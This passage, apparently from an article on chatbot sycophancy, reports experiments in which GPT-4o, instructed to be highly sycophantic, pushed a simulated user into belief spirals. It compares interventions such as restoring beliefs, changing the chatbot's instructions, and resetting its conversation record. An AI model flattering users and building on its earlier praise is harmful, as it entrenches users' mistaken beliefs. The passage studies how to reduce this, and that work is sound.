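Beaumaster and Schrater also replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, instructed to be highly sycophantic, but kept the simulated user. When they counted every ambiguous reply as support for the user's belief, the program that restored beliefs reduced the spiral rate from 100 to 16.5 percent. When they counted ambiguous replies as not supporting it, the rate fell only from 55.8 to 37.0 percent, and the simpler program that just pulled beliefs back did better, with no spirals. GPT-4o without the sycophantic instructions produced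 almost no spirals in the first place, which suggests that a company could achieve more by changing its chatbot's instructions than by monitoring its users.

Resetting the chatbot may be the nearest practical equivalent to resetting the user. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the largest total influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Restarting it without its record of the conversation would remove that influence even if the user's belief did not change. She could still restate her theory in her first message, and the chatbot could start flattering her again, but without building on its earlier praise.
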